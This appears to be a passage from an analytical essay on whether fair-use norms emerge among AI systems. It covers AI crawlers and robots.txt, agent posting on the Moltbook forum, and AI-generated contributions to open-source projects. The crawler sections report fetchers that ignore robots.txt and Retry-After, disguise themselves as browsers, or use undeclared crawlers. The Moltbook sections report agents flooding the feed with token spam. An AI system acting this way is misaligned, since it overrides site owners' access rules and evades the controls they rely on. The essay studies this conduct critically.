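Compliance with robots.txt seems to have worsened as AI traffic grew. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* found that 13.26% of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3.3% earlier. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports a TollBit figure of 15% for AI page fetchers in Europe in the first half of 2026. TollBit charges bots for access to websites, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. But if its 2025 total includes requests for pages that robots.txt doesn't restrict, the violation rate on restricted pages was higher than 13%. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites evidence that bots obey stricter instructions less.

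Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, tested the programs that fetch a page when a user asks an AI service a question. They set up two websites and put a tag in each address, so they could trace a request even if the fetcher hid its identity.

| Service | Checks robots.txt | Typical requests per question | Requests when the page is forbidden or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | 1 | 1 |
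| Anthropic | Yes, for 99.9% of page requests | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | No | 6 | 4–14 |

Because the test sites allowed all crawlers, these results show which fetchers check the rules but can't show whether any would break them. However, *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* (Southern, 2026) reports data showing that OpenAI's fetcher reaches sites that disallow it.

The companies disagree about what the norm covers. OpenAI argues that robots.txt may not apply when a user's question triggers the fetch. According to PPC Land, OpenAI had committed to obeying the file in this fetcher's documentation but removed that commitment in December 2025. Perplexity takes the same position, and Google has said much the same in its documentation since March 2026. Anthropic says that all its bots respect the file. OpenAI's argument has some merit, since the user could have opened the page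 in a browser. But Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also use a page fetched for one user to answer others, which a browser doesn't do. This reuse spares the site some repeat visits, but it makes the fetcher less like a person reading a page.

Robots.txt mostly governs access, not how much each crawler takes. The closest thing to a usage limit in these tests was Retry-After, a message an overloaded server sends to specify how long to wait before the next request, but none of the services waited.

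Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, provides a service that people and crawlers share. Its bandwidth for images and video rose by 50% between January 2024 and April 2025, mostly because of automated programs, according to its account in The Signpost (2025). A Wikimedia Foundation post quoted in jsr6720's *Robots all the way down* attributes at least 65% of the most expensive traffic to bots, but only about 35% of page views. By those figures, a bot's page view generates more than three times as much costly traffic as a person's. According to Wikimedia's slides for the IETF, an internet standards body, people tend to read popular pages, which nearby servers keep ready, while crawlers also visit obscure ones that only the main data centres can supply.

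### Blocking, charging and a new agreement

Site owners have responded by blocking crawlers. Cloudflare began to block AI crawlers by default in July 2025, and TollBit reported a 336% increase over the previous year in sites that blocked or redirected AI bots. Owners are selective about which crawlers they block. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) covers the 6,368 of the top 10,000 websites that had a readable robots.txt. Of these, 16.8% disallowed OpenAI's training crawler but only 6.7% disallowed its search crawler, perhaps because search can still send visitors.

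AI traffic kept growing despite the blocks. Digiday reports TollBit data showing one AI bot visit for every 50 human visits in the second quarter of 2025 and one for every 31 by the fourth. Traffic might have grown faster without the blocks, so the increase doesn't show that blocking failed. The evidence on charging is weaker. Bots ran into TollBit's paywall about 360% more often in the second quarter of 2025 than in the first, but that figure doesn't measure how many operators paid.

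Blocking also works best against bots that identify themselves. OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers do, while xAI's looks like an ordinary browser and sends requests from more than a thousand networks. A site can therefore block Anthropic's fetcher, the only one of the three that checks the rules, much more easily than xAI's. This gives operators a reason to disguise their bots. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a Cloudflare report from August 2025 that Perplexity was using undeclared crawlers.

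The most promising development is an agreement among AI companies to honour a shared signal in robots.txt that opts a site out of AI training. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each said on 30 October 2026 that they would honour it (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*). None of those three companies had implemented it by early November. An Anthropic employee drafted the proposal, and Anthropic also supports it. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, notes that publishers would still depend on the companies to keep their word.

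No model learned restraint in these cases. Engineers decide whether a fetcher reads robots.txt, so the learning agents are the operators, and site owners and their network providers impose the sanctions. The operators negotiated the opt-out norm without a regulator imposing it, but it covers what companies do with pages after fetching them and doesn't set a fair share of a site's capacity.

### Agents on Moltbook

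Moltbook is a forum modelled on Reddit that opened in January 2026, where AI agents write posts, comment and vote. Its scarce resource is attention, because posts compete for space in the feed. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *MoltNet* that posts about trading a platform token called mbc-20 made up 96% of everything published on 9 February.

Some agents objected to the token traffic. Feng and colleagues studied 148,000 agents and found 886 posts about it in communities devoted to other subjects. Of these, 305 were complaints, such as that every other post was spam. Complaints appeared in 21 of the 30 communities that discussed token posts they had received, and in 30 of the 60 that discussed the traffic without receiving any.

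Feng and colleagues describe these complaints as enforcing norms, which seems too strong. The dataset contains about 600,000 token posts, or roughly 2,000 for every complaint. That ratio excludes complaints made in comments, but there would have to be very many of them to change it much. The complaints suggest that some agents recognised a shared standard, but they don't show that anyone posted less because of them.

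In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) examined a larger sample of 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments and found "no evidence of agents enforcing community norms". Agents cast only 1,084 downvotes on comments. On posts, the number of downvotes was 0.6% of the number of upvotes, whereas on Reddit downvotes typically make up 10–20% of all votes. Downvoting takes an agent almost no effort, so the effort of punishing can't explain why agents did it so rarely.

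Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, are more optimistic. In 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments, they found that posts containing instructions drew a higher proportion of cautionary replies than other posts did. But they identified instructions and cautionary replies by keywords, so a post could count as an instruction because it contained "use" or "should", and a reply could count as enforcement because it contained "risky". Agents may have been warning one another about dangerous advice, or technical posts may have attracted technical vocabulary.

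Disapproval can only support a norm if it changes behaviour. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), Li, Li and Zhou compared what agents wrote next with their highest- and lowest-scoring earlier posts. Agents moved no closer to their popular posts, and no further from their unpopular ones, than they would have if the scores had been random. This is good evidence that approval taught them little, but weaker evidence about disapproval, because downvotes were so rare that most of the low-scoring posts had probably just been ignored.

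### Platform rules and owners' instructions

Moltbook's operators had much more influence than its agents. Agents fetch a checklist from the platform and carry it out, and they did this every 30 minutes for most of the period studied. Around 1 March, the operators redesigned the checklist and added the line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while". Daily posts then fell by 48%. The redesign also changed other things, and the data cover only a few days afterwards. However, earlier advice to upvote good posts had little effect while it was outside the checklist.

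Another of the platform's apparent successes is less convincing. On 8 February, it limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours, and their average number of first-day actions fell by 88%, from 32.9 to 4.0. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the fall to the limit. But posts per agent hardly changed, while other actions, mostly comments, fell from about 29 per agent to fewer than one, far below what the limit allowed. The token flood peaked the next day, and the number of new agents nearly tripled. Many of these new agents may have been accounts set up only to post tokens.

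It is also unclear whether these studies measure the behaviour of agents or of the people prompting them. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) reports that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents the platform claimed to have. Li reasoned that agents running on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while human prompting makes the timing irregular. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

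Timing is an imperfect test of whether an agent acts independently. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents, but many of these agents' actions came less than a second apart, which suggests scripts rather than people typing. A regular schedule doesn't prove independence either, because owners write the files that shape what an agent believes and how it communicates (*When Agents Talk*, 2026). An agent's complaint about spam could therefore reflect the model's training, the owner's file or a direct request from the owner.

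The clearest successful sanction came from the platform. Four accounts had written 32% of all comments in Li's data, and their share fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened. Agents voiced a norm against flooding the feed, but the platform's operators enforced it, and there is little sign that agents learned from one another how much they should post.

### Maintainers of open-source software

Open-source projects let anyone report a bug or propose a code change, which a maintainer then has to review. AI makes these contributions much easier to produce but leaves much of the checking to maintainers. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) reports that many projects receive more contributions made wholly or partly with AI than they can review.

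*Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) traced the use of AI in 120,918 bug reports from 101 projects. Maintainers confirmed 25.51% of the reports as valid. The researchers then submitted 53 reports of bugs that AI had found, following their own guidelines on evidence and human accountability, and maintainers confirmed 69.81%. The researchers probably took more care than the average contributor, so the guidelines may not explain all of the difference. But the result suggests that the strain comes largely from contributors who skip the checking rather than from the use of AI itself.

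One response is to remove the incentive to submit. The curl project, which makes a widely used data-transfer tool, decided to stop paying for bug reports after a flood of poor AI-written ones, according to a news report cited in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026).

Other projects have written rules. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found 281 policies on AI contributions among 2,000 popular projects and 36 other well-known projects and organisations. Of these policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI, 14.9% forbid it and 48.8% require contributors to disclose it. The most common countermeasures include closing pull requests quickly, banning users and refusing fully autonomous agents. Hora and Robbes separately surveyed 1,000 projects and found that 74% of the policies required human involvement, as summarised in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026).

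Of the rules in the three cases, these come closest to a fairness norm. In effect, contributors must do some of the work themselves before they take up a maintainer's time. Maintainers also have a reason to enforce the rules, because closing a bad pull request saves them from reviewing it. But people developed the norm and imposed it on the users of AI. Nobody has established how well contributors follow it. A maintainer who closes pull requests on suspicion will also sometimes reject honest work, much as false reports removed compliant agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations.

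### How conditions differ from the simulations

The simulated lake is a much easier place to maintain a norm than any of these settings:

| Condition | GovSim lake | Websites | Moltbook | Open-source projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | Five agents | A few large operators and many small ones | About 120,000 agents that posted, with far fewer owners | Anyone with an account |
| Identity | Fixed and known | Self-declared and easy to fake | Named agents, often with the same owner | Named accounts that are easy to replace |
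| Cost of leaving | Agents can't leave | Low for one site, high for the whole web | Almost none | Low for occasional contributors |
| Visibility of use | Everyone learns every catch | Each site sees only its own traffic | Posts are public, but who directed them is unclear | Contributions are public, but the use of AI may not be |

The threat of losing future benefits can support restraint on GovSim's lake, but it means little to an agent that will soon stop acting. Of the Moltbook agents with at least five actions, 92.7% had stopped acting more than two days before the 40-day study ended. It also matters whether others can see how much an agent uses. A GovSim agent can object to a 20-ton catch because the moderator announces it, but a website owner can't see how heavily a crawler is loading everyone else's servers.

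Large crawler operators come closest to the conditions in Ostrom's successful communities. There are only a few of them, they deal with the same websites year after year, and they can't easily stop using the web. This may be why they could agree on a training opt-out. But the agreement doesn't bind a small operator whose crawler passes for a browser.
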